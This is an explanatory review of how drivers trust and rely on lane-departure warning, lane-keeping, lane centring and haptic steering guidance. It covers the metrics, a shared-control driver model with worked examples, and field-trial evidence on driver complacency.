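# Driver reliance on lane-keeping and haptic steering assistance under fatigue, distraction and poor visibility

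## Lane-support systems and the meaning of trust, reliance and lane-departure risk

Lane-support systems help drivers stay in their lane. The simplest sound an alarm when the car nears the edge of its lane, and the most active steer continuously. *Road-Departure Prevention in an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Situation* (Katzourakis, de Winter and colleagues, 2014) reports that Nissan has sold a lane-keeping system in Japan since 2001, and that Toyota and Honda followed in 2002 and 2003 with systems that apply torque to the steering wheel. It cites an estimate that lane departure is relevant in 179,000 crashes a year in the United States, up to 7,500 of them fatal. The usual causes are inattention, fatigue, impairment, distraction and poor steering in an emergency.

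Drivers adjust to these systems by steering less or looking away for longer, even though none of the systems takes over driving. Whether that is sensible depends on how well the system works on that stretch of road, in that light. A tired driver who would have drifted onto the verge may stay in the lane because the car steers back, but may also be slow to notice when the car stops correcting.

### Four kinds of lane support

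A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m motorway lane, has 0.85 m of space on each side. If it is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) on a straight road and starts to drift right at 0.2 m/s while the driver looks down at a phone, its heading is off by less than half a degree. Its right-hand edge will still reach the line in a little over four seconds, after about 118 m.

Most lane-support systems use a camera to find the lane lines and work out the car's position from them, so they depend on clear markings. Worn paint, low contrast and bad weather can all degrade the camera's reading, as Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, a study of production cars.

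**Lane departure warning** acts only when the car comes close to the line or crosses it, by beeping, flashing or shaking the wheel or seat. The driver then has to look up, work out what is wrong and steer, and the car moves another 0.2 m to the right for every second this takes. *The Effect of Haptic Support Systems on Driver Performance* (Petermeijer, Abbink and colleagues, 2015) defines a warning as an on/off signal that fires when some quantity passes a threshold, and describes choosing that threshold as probably the hardest part of the design. Drivers learn to ignore an alarm that comes too early and have no time to react to one that comes too late.

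**Lane-keeping assistance** acts at about the same moment but moves the car, using a brief steering torque or, on some models, light braking. Many designs predict where the car will be a moment later. Katzourakis and colleagues used a look-ahead of 0.7 seconds in a simulated road-departure system at 50 km/h. With that setting, the drifting car in the example would get its first push to the left with 0.14 m of lane remaining. The push ends once the car is heading back, and the driver steers alone again.

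With **lane centring**, the drift hardly develops because the system steers continuously and corrects displacements of only a few centimetres. The driver on the phone may notice nothing. Combined with adaptive cruise control, which maintains the speed and the gap to the car ahead, lane centring becomes partial automation.

**Haptic guidance** is also continuous, but the term refers to help delivered as a torque on the steering wheel that grows with the error and that the driver can follow or resist. Most of the evidence on it comes from simulators. Petermeijer and colleagues reviewed 70 experiments on haptic driver support, including warnings as well as guidance, and 10 of them took place in real vehicles. Lane centring that works through the steering wheel overlaps with haptic guidance. The two differ largely in authority, meaning how strongly the system's torque acts compared with the driver's.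 Authority ranges from torque that the driver can easily overrule to systems that turn the front wheels whatever the driver does with the steering wheel, which is one of the arrangements that Katzourakis and colleagues tested.

The engineering body SAE International sorts these functions into levels. Warning and lane-keeping assistance are both Level 0, "no driving automation", because a momentary push does not count as sustained control. Lane centring alone is Level 1, and partial automation is Level 2. At all these levels, the driver has to watch for other vehicles and obstacles and take over when the system cannot handle a situation. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) likewise describes drivers with lane warning or lane centring as having much the same responsibilities as drivers with neither.

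### How common the systems are

The best American figures come from PARTS, a partnership of nine carmakers and the US Department of Transportation. Its *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), published by the non-profit MITRE, covers about 98 million vehicles. The shares below are of vehicles built in each model year.

| System | 2015 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 (to 31 July) |
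|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | 12.6% | 62.1% | 84.2% | 92.5% |
| Lane-keeping assistance | 1.4% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 86.3% |
| Lane centring | 0.8% | 18.1% | 49.4% | 53.9% |
| Partial automation | 0% | 4.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The nine companies account for roughly 80% of the US market and do not include Tesla. Each company decided which of its cars met the definitions, with no performance test, so weak and strong systems count the same. Yang and colleagues still used the 86.3% figure for lane-keeping assistance in their 2026 paper, and no newer model-year count seems to have replaced it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) gives a higher figure for partial automation, at more than half of new models on sale in 2023. It counts models that offer the feature as standard or as an option, while PARTS counts cars built with it.

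Lane-support systems are much less common in cars already on the road than in new ones. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council, which also cites a 2025 forecast by the Highway Loss Data Institute that 54% of registered vehicles will have lane departure warning by 2029 and 24% will have adaptive cruise control with lane centring. For Europe, S&P Global's *What's really driving the aftermarket in 2026?* (2026) forecasts that over 132 million vehicles will have some form of driver assistance by the end of 2026, and over 26 million will be at Level 2 or above. Its other figures imply a total of about 440 million vehicles, so these shares are roughly 30% and 6%.

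Not all drivers leave their lane-support systems on. According to Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts*, IIHS researchers checked nearly 2,400 vehicles at dealerships around Washington, D.C. They found lane departure warning or prevention switched on in 87% of the cars that had it, up from 51% eight years earlier.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

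That rise may reflect a rise in trust, but trust and reliance are separate. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose definition many later researchers adopted, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Beliefs shape the attitude, which shapes intentions and then actions, but other factors can interfere along the way. A driver who trusts the lane centring may still leave it off for a five-minute trip.

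Reliance also depends on self-confidence. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found that people doing warehouse-management and ship-detection tasks used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. If the same holds for driving, a driver who trusts the system but has more confidence in their own steering will keep steering.

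Conversely, a driver can rely on a system without trusting it. A driver who thinks the lane-keeping is mediocre may still rely on it at two in the morning because the alternative is stopping. A more extreme case comes from telephone interviews with Infiniti owners described by Katzourakis and colleagues. In those interviews, 22% of owners did not know they were using their car's lane departure prevention, so they could not have trusted it. The interviews do not show whether those owners also steered less carefully because of the system.

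Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation in general that had measured both trust and reliance (which they call dependence) and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised actual use. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports mixed results among driving studies, with several finding a correlation between trust and how closely drivers monitored the road and others finding none. In the paper's own simulator experiment, 40 drivers used a Level 3 system, which permits the driver to do something else until it requests a takeover. When the system swerved badly for about 20 seconds, trust fell and monitoring rose at once. Monitoring dropped back as soon as the swerving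 ended, but trust took longer to recover, so for a while these drivers were relying on a system they trusted less than before.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and both can be excessive. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for the behaviour. Use is switching automation on or off by choice. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring, and disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without considering the effect on the person left in charge. Lee and See use "calibration" for how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds what the automation can do is over-trust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after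 the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

Over-trust and over-reliance often go together, but either can occur alone. Suppose heavy spray has hidden the lane lines from the camera. A driver who believes the system still works perfectly, but keeps both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the road out of habit, is over-trusting the system, though this has done no harm yet. Another driver knows the camera cannot see the lines through spray but still reads a message for five seconds, while the car covers 139 m. This driver relies too much on the system despite judging it accurately. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) also distinguishes willingness to hand over control from the ability to take it back, since a person can willingly hand over control while being unable to resume it, or can distrust the automation and still be capable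 of intervening.

Spray is also a reason not to aim for a single level of trust. Lee and See describe trust as having low resolution when large changes in the automation's capability produce only small changes in trust. A driver who trusts the system equally on a dry afternoon and in a night storm may have about the right level of trust on average but far too much in the storm.

Lane departure warning does not steer, so relying on it differs from relying on steering assistance. Patton, following earlier work on alarms, separates compliance (acting on an alert) from reliance in a narrow sense (taking the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong). For example, a driver relies on the warning by looking at a phone for longer because no alert has sounded. Drivers comply less with a system that gives false alarms and rely less on one that misses lane departures.

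### Measuring the car and measuring the driver

Researchers estimate lane-departure risk from the car's path, starting with lateral error, the distance between the middle of the car and the middle of the lane. The first row below gives an invented track for the drifting car, sampled once a second, with positions to the right counted as positive. The second row shows how the same six seconds might go with lane centring switched on.

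| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without assistance (m) | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With lane centring (m) | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The standard deviation of lateral position, SDLP, expresses how much the car weaves:

$$\mathrm{SDLP}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the position at each sample, $\bar{y}$ the average position and $n$ the number of samples. Without assistance the average is 0.2 m. The squared differences from it are 0.09, 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.04 and 0.16, which add up to 0.34. Dividing by 5 and taking the square root gives an SDLP of 0.26 m.

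Time to line crossing, TLC, is the time left before the edge of the car reaches the line if nothing changes:

$$\mathrm{TLC}=\frac{d}{v_{\mathrm{lat}}}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the car's edge and the line it is approaching, and $v_{\mathrm{lat}}$ is its sideways speed towards that line. (Fuller versions also allow for the curve of the road and of the car's path.) At the fifth second the gap is 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25 m and the car is moving right at 0.2 m/s, so TLC is 1.25 seconds. One second earlier it was 2.25.

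The measures detect different dangers. A car that runs dead straight with its wheels 10 cm from the line has an SDLP of zero, and only the lateral error shows the danger. Counted departures are the most direct measure, but they are rare, and the unassisted track contains none even though the car is just over a second from the line. SDLP also depends on the length of the recording, since a longer one includes slower wandering. The three-second SDLP that Yang and colleagues use for production cars is therefore not comparable with the SDLP of a half-hour simulator drive.

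Measuring reliance requires data on the driver, such as the torque they apply to the steering wheel. In Toyota's logs, Yang and colleagues found a median driver torque of 30 raw units while the lane-keeping function was steering and 135 while it was not. Torque also depends on the road, so a change in torque after a dashboard message may not be a response to the message. Drivers made hard steering inputs 1.65 times as often after the dashboard reported the lane as lost, but the ratio fell to 0.83, statistically indistinguishable from no effect, once the researchers adjusted for the cornering that the road required.

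Glance time, usually measured with an eye tracker, shows how long the driver looks away from the road, but a driver can look at the road without taking it in. Trust questionnaires measure only the driver's attitude toward the system. Ebinger and colleagues measured trust with one spoken question, asked eight times per drive and answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

A researcher who has only the car's path can easily misread it when assistance is on. With lane centring, the invented track has an SDLP of 0.10 m instead of 0.26 m, and TLC never falls below 6.5 seconds. The system produced this improvement, which would usually be attributed to a much steadier driver. The driver did the same thing in both rows, looking at a phone. The car was safer for those six seconds, but a low SDLP under assistance is very weak evidence of whether the driver was alert. Judging alertness requires measuring the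 driver's own torque and glances, or switching the assistance off and timing how long the driver takes to notice.

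## How a driver and a steering system share the wheel

With haptic guidance switched on, the driver and a motor both turn the steering wheel, and their combined torque steers the car. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe three ways a driver can respond when the motor pulls. The driver can relax and let the wheel move, stiffen the arms and resist, or actively give way and add to the pull. Part of this response is reflex, so a driver may rely on the motor or resist it without deciding to.

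A torque sensor in the steering column measures part of how the driver and the system share the wheel. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (Wang, Suga and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator experiment in which ten men changed lanes and back again between cones at 50 km/h. The root mean square of the drivers' steering torque was 1.10 N·m without guidance, 0.79 N·m with moderate guidance and 0.60 N·m with guidance twice as strong. Forearm sensors showed no significant change in how tightly the men gripped the wheel.

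Lower driver torque, though, may mean either that the driver is leaving the work to the motor or that the driver is steering as carefully as ever but needs less effort. Distinguishing between these requires a model of what the driver is trying to do. In *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built such a model, which represents reliance as a number.

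### What the driver watches

Salvucci and Gray (2004), in *A two-point visual control model of steering*, proposed that drivers steer by the visual direction of two points on the road. A near point, just ahead of the car, shows whether the car is in the middle of its lane, and a far point shows where the road goes next. Drivers only have to notice whether the two points are moving sideways in their view and whether the near one is off-centre. Some earlier models required drivers to estimate the curvature of the bend, which people do badly.

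The evidence that drivers steer by two points on the road, one near and one far, is decent but not overwhelming. Land and Horwood found that drivers who could see only two thin strips of road, one about 8 m ahead and the other 0.8 to 0.9 seconds ahead, steered as precisely as drivers who saw all of it. But only three people took part, and Chatziastros and colleagues later found no benefit from adding the far strip. In *The Two-Point Visual Control Model of Steering*, Neumann and Deml (2011) tested 42 students on a simulated road with very tight bends. Lane position varied no more with two strips than with the full road (SDLP of roughly 0.26 m against 0.28 m).

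That comparison leaves out eight students, most of them because they ran far out of the lane. Nearly all such excursions happened when only the strips were visible. So two points seem to be enough for most people on that road, though about one in five struggled.

Wang and colleagues placed the near point 0.3 seconds ahead in their simulations, which is 5 m at 60 km/h, and the far point 1.0 second ahead, or about 17 m. From these the driver forms a target angle for the steering wheel, $\varphi'$:

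$$\varphi'(t+t_p)=a_1e_y+a_2\int e_y\,dt+a_3e_\theta$$

Here $e_y$ is the lateral error at the near point, and $e_\theta$ is the angle between the car's direction of travel and the road at the far point. The constants $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ set how strongly the driver reacts to each term. The integral adds up past error, so the driver eventually corrects a small offset that persists. The processing delay, $t_p$, is the time between seeing the road and deciding on a steering angle, and it is the only part of the model that represents inattention.

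### From an angle to a torque

The motor has its own version of the same two points, with the far one 0.7 seconds ahead, and turns them into a guidance torque, $T_h$:

$$T_h=K_1(a_1'e_y'+a_2'\dot e_y'+a_3'e_\theta'+a_4'\dot e_\theta')$$

The dots denote rates of change. Reacting to how fast an error is growing is tiring for a person, so Wang and colleagues had the motor do it. In their experiment they capped $T_h$ at 5 N·m, which on an ordinary steering wheel feels like a weight of about 3 kg hanging from the rim, and a driver who disagrees with the motor can overpower it.

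The driver's own torque, $T_d$, comes from this equation:

$$T_d+t_{nms}\dot T_d=K_d\varphi'-K_{hg}T_h+K_{nms}(\varphi'-\varphi)$$

On the right-hand side, $K_d\varphi'$ is the driver's effort to hold the target angle, based on what the driver sees, and $K_{hg}T_h$ is the share of the guidance that the driver cancels. The term with $K_{nms}$ is a reflex in which the arms act like a spring, pulling the wheel from its actual angle, $\varphi$, towards the target. On the left-hand side, $t_{nms}$ is the muscles' lag of about 0.1 seconds in producing torque.

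If we ignore that lag, the left-hand side is just $T_d$. Adding the motor's torque to both sides gives the total that the driver and the motor apply to the wheel:

$$T_d+T_h=K_d\varphi'+K_{nms}(\varphi'-\varphi)+(1-K_{hg})T_h$$

(The tyres add a torque of their own that tries to straighten the wheel.)

The last term describes how much the driver relies on the guidance. When $K_{hg}$ is 0, all of the guidance gets through and the driver is relying on it heavily. When $K_{hg}$ is 1, the driver cancels the guidance completely and the car behaves as it would in manual driving. Lower values therefore mean stronger reliance. The model doesn't cover a driver who actively adds to the motor's pull, because that would require a negative $K_{hg}$ and the model's minimum is 0.

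### Three degrees of reliance, worked through

Wang and colleagues simulated high reliance ($K_d$ = 2.0, $K_{hg}$ = 0), medium reliance (3.0 and 0.5) and low reliance (4.0 and 1.0), and compared them with manual driving ($K_d$ = 4.0). The table gives torques in N·m for a hypothetical car in a bend that needs a wheel angle of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). The wheel is already at that angle, so the reflex term is zero. The guidance torque is assumed to be 1.0 N·m, which is realistic because the gains in the paper's simulations give about 0.95 N·m for a car in the middle of its lane on a steady bend. The last two columns show the total before the driver has adapted to the change.

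| Setting | Driver's torque | Total torque | Total if guidance stops | Total if guidance wrongly doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 2.0 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Low reliance | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Medium reliance | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| High reliance | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

While the guidance is right, all three guided drivers supply 1.0 N·m, half of what manual driving takes, and the car follows the same path. They differ only in how they respond when the guidance changes. The low-reliance driver makes up for the change after a short muscle lag, whereas the high-reliance driver is left with half the torque that the bend requires. In the model, reliance is therefore how the driver's torque responds to the motor's, and the level of the driver's torque can be a poor measure of it.

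### What the fourteen drivers did

To see whether real drivers fit this pattern, Wang and colleagues had fifteen men drive a simulated expressway at the University of Tokyo. They discarded one poor recording and analysed the other fourteen. The simulator held the speed at 60 km/h. The men, whose average age was 26.6, held the wheel at "ten and two" and were told to stay on the lane's centreline as accurately as possible, both with and without guidance. The researchers then searched for the gains that best reproduced each man's steering torque. They used only the second half of the course, so that the drivers had time to get used to the guidance.

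The model's average fit was 76% for manual driving and 69% with guidance, where 100% would be a perfect match. The worst guided fit was 52%. When the fitted model drove the course in place of the driver, with guidance on, its path differed from the real driver's by 0.22 m on average. That error is reasonable for such a simple model, but it is about a quarter of the free space on either side of a 1.8 m car in the simulator's 3.6 m lane.

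The average $K_d$ fell from 3.76 in manual driving to 3.15 with guidance, and it fell for eleven of the fourteen men. The fitted values of $K_{hg}$ ranged from 0.002 to 0.971, nearly the whole scale. $K_d$ dropped by 37% to 43% in the three men whose $K_{hg}$ was below 0.04, and the three men whose $K_d$ rose all had a $K_{hg}$ above 0.78. Taken at face value, these results suggest that some drivers handed over much of the steering within one session and others almost none, on the same road with the same motor.

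There is reason to be careful with those individual values, because each man's guided $K_d$ minus twice his $K_{hg}$ is between 1.9 and 2.5. This is close to the line on which the three simulated settings sit, where every driver produces the same torque as long as the guidance works as intended. The data therefore provided little information for distinguishing men who relied strongly on the guidance from those who relied on it weakly, except when a man's steering conflicted with the motor's. Such conflicts were probably rare, because the men were aiming for the centreline and the motor was set to follow it too. On real roads drivers like to cut bends, and Abbink and colleagues describe drivers who sometimes fought the guidance in their simulator, apparently because it was steering toward a different path.

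Some of the spread in $K_{hg}$ may therefore be an artefact. Wang and colleagues met a related problem when they fitted the driver's torque alone, so they added the target angle as a second quantity to match. The processing delay was also hard to estimate. In seven of the fourteen guided fits it fell at the edge of the range the researchers allowed, five times at the top (0.3 seconds) and twice at the bottom (0.01 seconds). These problems do not undermine the finding that average steering effort dropped, which agrees with the lane-change experiment. But the model is better evidence for how reliance could work than for how much any one of these men relied on the system.

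### Who gains from relying, and who loses

In the simulations, three artificial drivers replaced the fourteen men. They were identical except for their processing delays of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. Wang and colleagues cite a normal range of 0.01 to 0.3 seconds, so the slowest driver represents someone whose attention has slipped. They simulated each driver on the same bend at each degree of reliance and recorded the lateral error.

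Neither guidance nor the degree of reliance on it made an evident difference for the driver with the 0.1-second delay. This driver was already steering on up-to-date information, so the motor had little to correct. The driver with the 0.5-second delay did much better with guidance, and the error shrank as reliance increased. The driver with the 0.3-second delay fell in between. These results match simulator experiments in which guidance lowered lane-departure risk in tired drivers.

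This follows from the equations. A delayed driver steers for where the car was half a second ago, more than 8 m back at 60 km/h. Lowering $K_d$ reduces the weight of this delayed information, and lowering $K_{hg}$ lets through more of a torque that has no human delay.

Wang and colleagues then switched the guidance off 70 seconds into the drive, in the middle of a bend. Lateral error jumped for all three drivers, and most for those who relied most on the guidance. This follows from the table above. When the guidance stops, the high-reliance driver is supplying only 1.0 N·m of the 2.0 N·m the bend needs, so the car runs wide until the driver makes up the difference.

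The researchers suggest that real drivers might balance better lane-keeping against the risk of a sudden loss, with inattentive drivers choosing to rely more on the system. Drivers would probably struggle to do this well, because the system helps them in every bend but a sudden loss may not happen for months.

### The one-second assumption

In the cut-out simulation, every driver kept the old gains for one second, about 17 m of travel at 60 km/h, and then switched to the manual ones. It seems wrong to use the same one second for the driver with the 0.1-second delay and the driver with the 0.5-second delay, because someone who is slow to process the road ahead will probably also be slow to notice that the assistance has stopped. The simulation therefore probably understates the effect of a cut-out on the slower driver, who benefits most from relying on the system.

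One second also looks short compared with measured driver reaction times. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) had 32 drivers supervise partial automation in a simulator until it let the car drift out of its lane in a bend. The drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, and none stayed in the lane. The paper also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car out of its lane on a straight road. Drivers using partial automation took an average of 1.27 seconds to steer, with a standard deviation of 0.61, compared with 0.69 seconds for drivers steering themselves. If those times were roughly normally distributed, about two in three drivers using automation needed more than a second. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*,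 Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) report that drivers in earlier laboratory work took around one to two seconds to react to urgent steering failures, and note that steering can take considerably longer to settle.

The difference matters because a car that turns too little drifts outwards roughly with the square of time. If the missing torque leaves the car 0.5 m/s² short of the sideways acceleration it needs (an invented but modest figure), it drifts 0.25 m in one second, 0.76 m in 1.74 seconds and 1.0 m in two. A 1.8 m car that started in the middle of the 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m on each side, so it crosses the line if the driver needs two seconds to recover, whereas a driver who recovers in one second barely notices the failure.

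Wang and colleagues' one-second assumption applies to a driver with both hands on the wheel, who would feel the torque disappear. Drivers under partial automation often have their hands off the wheel, and Paula and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.3 seconds for getting them back. One second is plausible for an alert driver who is holding the wheel, but optimistic for a distracted one.

The simulated drivers also switch back to manual gains too completely. After one second, no effect of the guidance remains, whereas Petermeijer and colleagues note that guidance may leave aftereffects. Mole and colleagues report that a near-and-far-point model can reproduce the car's position and heading after a silent failure but not the driver's steering movements. That gap matters for a model of the driver's arms, and it is a reason to trust the ranking of the three settings more than the size of any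 particular error.

### Why drivers might rely more when they see less

In the simulations, the researchers set how much each driver relied on the steering system. They hypothesize that real drivers weight what they see and what they feel by how reliable each one is, an idea that comes from research on perception.

Ernst and Banks (2002) asked people to judge the height of a ridge, about 55 mm, that they saw on a screen through stereo glasses and felt with a thumb and finger through force-feedback devices. By touch alone, people could tell heights apart when they differed by about 8.5%. By sight alone, the figure was 4% with a clean image and 20% with the noisiest. People then used both senses together, with the seen and felt heights set slightly apart to show how much each sense counted. Their judgements followed sight when the image was clean and shifted towards touch as it got noisier.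 The shift was close to the statistical optimum, which on those figures is a weight on vision of about 0.82 with a clean image and 0.15 with the noisiest. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have set these weights within the one second that each ridge was available.

"Statistically best" has an exact meaning here. If two estimates have independent errors, the combination with the smallest variance weights each by one over its own variance. Applied to steering, let $\sigma_v$ be the typical error in the driver's own view of where the lane centre is, and $\sigma_h$ the typical error in the position that the guidance is steering for. The weight on the guidance is then:

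$$w_h=\frac{1/\sigma_h^2}{1/\sigma_h^2+1/\sigma_v^2}$$

Suppose the guidance stays accurate to 0.2 m. On a clear day the driver sees the lane centre to within 0.1 m, so $w_h$ = 25/(25 + 100) = 0.20. When the light fades and $\sigma_v$ rises to 0.3 m, $w_h$ becomes 25/(25 + 11.1) = 0.69. The driver now mostly follows the system instead of mostly ignoring it, even though the system has not changed. With these numbers the driver is right to do so, because combining the guidance with vision gives an error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.3 m from vision alone.

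Some evidence suggests that this kind of weighting also affects how people tense their muscles. In *Human impedance modulation to improve visuo-haptic perception*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) had people follow a moving target with their wrist while a robotic handle guided them. When the target was blurry, people relaxed the opposing muscles of the forearm, which let the handle move them more. When the handle's guidance was noisy and the target was sharp, they stiffened. In the driver model, relaxing corresponds to a low $K_{hg}$ and stiffening to a high one. The task was not driving, however. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that an earlier study with the same tracking task found the opposite pattern, because people in that study could strengthen the guidance by tensing the wrist.

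It is still mostly a hypothesis that the findings on ridges and wrists apply to lane-keeping. Wang and colleagues fitted one fixed $K_{hg}$ per man and did not vary how well the men could see, so their experiment could not show whether the weight changes with visibility. The independence condition is also doubtful for cars, since the camera and the driver look at the same lane lines, and fog or worn paint can spoil both views at once. Ernst and Banks kept the difference between the seen and felt heights to at most 11%, and note that people may discount one of the senses when the two disagree strongly, so a driver whose car pulls hard towards a crash barrier will presumably stop averaging them.

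### Over-trust as a wrong estimate

The weighting formula needs a value for $\sigma_h$, but no instrument displays it to the driver, who has only a belief about how accurate the system is. This belief is close to what Lee and See mean by trust, and the weight that follows from it is reliance. A driver over-trusts the system when they assume a $\sigma_h$ smaller than the true one.

Suppose worn markings have raised the true $\sigma_h$ to 0.6 m, but the driver still assumes 0.2 m and weights the guidance accordingly. The resulting error is

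$$\sqrt{w_h^2\sigma_h^2+(1-w_h)^2\sigma_v^2}$$

with the old weight and the new, larger $\sigma_h$. The table gives the outcome for three levels of visibility.

| Driver's own error, $\sigma_v$ | Weight on guidance | Error if guidance is as good as assumed | Error if guidance is really at 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.20 | 0.09 m | 0.14 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.50 | 0.14 m | 0.32 m |
| 0.3 m | 0.69 | 0.17 m | 0.43 m |

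The same mistaken belief adds 0.05 m of error on a clear day and 0.26 m in bad light, because the driver relies on the guidance most in bad light. In the last row, the driver would have done better to ignore the guidance, since the error is 0.43 m and the eyes alone would give 0.3 m. With a weight of 0.69, following the guidance becomes worse than ignoring it once the true $\sigma_h$ passes about 0.41 m, roughly twice what the driver assumed. Too little trust also increases error. In the same bad light, a driver who ignored guidance that really was good to 0.2 m would have an error of 0.3 m instead of 0.17 m.

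## How reliance grows with use

Drivers form their beliefs about a lane-support system mostly by using it. A cautious new owner holds the wheel and watches whether the car follows the lines. If it does so on that trip and the next fifty, the owner eventually watches less closely. This change is based mostly on kilometres in which nothing went wrong, which are weak evidence of how often the system fails.

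### What uneventful kilometres can teach

Suppose a lane-centring system lets the car drift out of its lane without warning once every 20,000 km on average (an invented figure). A driver who covers 1,000 km in the first month has a 95% chance of seeing no such failure. After a year and 15,000 km, that chance is still 47%, so nearly half of such drivers would have seen nothing to distinguish the system from a perfect one.

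After a year of trouble-free commuting, most drivers would feel surer of the system than the evidence justifies. As a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing has gone wrong in $n$ kilometres, the driver can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about $3/n$ per kilometre. So 15,000 km without a failure is enough to rule out an average of one failure every 4,000 km, but not one every 10,000 km.

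Psychologists call the resulting decline in checking complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments and concluded that it occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not prevent it. Their model includes a feedback loop in which a person who checks less without consequences tends to check even less. A failure should make people check more, although in the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues drivers went back to monitoring less as soon as the car stopped swerving.

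The complacency account fits driving only in part. In a laboratory, the researcher assigns the competing tasks. A driver whose car is steering itself down a motorway has less to do than before and chooses to take on another task, such as using a phone or eating. Complacency explains why that driver then watches the road badly, but not why the driver took on the other task. It also doesn't predict whether this change in behaviour takes an hour or a month.

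It is also hard to say when less checking becomes too little, because that depends on a failure rate the driver doesn't know.

### Four weeks with a partially automated car

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 in place of their own cars for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that adds lane centring. Cameras recorded when the drivers took both hands off the wheel or handled a phone or the car's controls. Both hands-off driving and phone handling became more likely the longer the drivers used Pilot Assist. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than in manual driving, which suggests that the automatic steering made the difference.

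IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) was corrected after the researchers found errors in the video coding and recoded all the Volvo footage. It reports that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. In a later analysis of the same ten drivers, however, 17 is the ratio between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks. Compared with the drivers' own first two weeks of Pilot Assist, the odds of taking both hands off the wheel rose by a factor of about 9.5.

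That later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025), adds two more groups from the Boston area, for a total of 29 drivers. The table covers driving above 40 km/h on motorways and similar roads. "Side tasks" are those that need hands and eyes, such as handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming. Each cell gives weeks 1–2, then weeks 3–4.

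| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10) | Group C (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with Pilot Assist, whole group | 1.6, 1.0 | 2.4, 0.6 | 18.0, 7.9 |
| Time on side tasks with Pilot Assist | 5.7%, 18.8% | 7.4%, 24.7% | 31.8%, 33.7% |
| Time on side tasks in manual driving | 12.1%, 16.8% | 12.8%, 9.6% | 15.2%, 18.7% |
| Both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist | 0.5%, 6.2% | 0.1%, 0.0% | 1.5%, 2.0% |

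Drivers in groups A and B were cautious with Pilot Assist at first but grew used to it. They spent less time on side tasks with it than without it in the first two weeks, and more in the last two. Group C showed no such change because its drivers did side tasks for about a third of their Pilot Assist time from the beginning.

The hours in the first row are too few to put much weight on the size of any of these changes. The ten drivers in group A averaged about ten minutes of recorded Pilot Assist driving in the first fortnight and six in the second. Their hands-off driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, which is from about half a minute to just under four minutes for the whole group. The 95% confidence interval on the factor of 9.5 runs from 2.7 to 33. In group B, side tasks in the second fortnight add up to roughly nine minutes, nearly all of it eating, grooming and the like, so one or two meals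 could account for most of the total. It is reassuring that two separate groups changed in the same direction, but the data can't show how much a typical driver changes.

Group C's drivers averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, about twelve times as much as group A's. If reliance grows with hours of use rather than weeks of ownership, they may have passed through a cautious stage in a few days, and a two-week average would hide it. But there are other explanations. The trainers had stressed the system's benefits to group C but its limits to groups A and B. A software update before group B's trial had also made the lane centring cut out less often, for example in bends and at exits without lane lines. The trial's design makes it impossible to separate these causes.

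Drivers also used the automation somewhat less in the second half of the trial. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some people tried it cautiously and then decided against it. Their dropping out could by itself raise the average share of time that drivers using the system spend on activities such as eating. If two drivers use the system equally, and one eats for 30% of that time while the other never does, the average is 15%. If the second driver then stops using the system, the average rises to 30%, although neither driver eats more than before.

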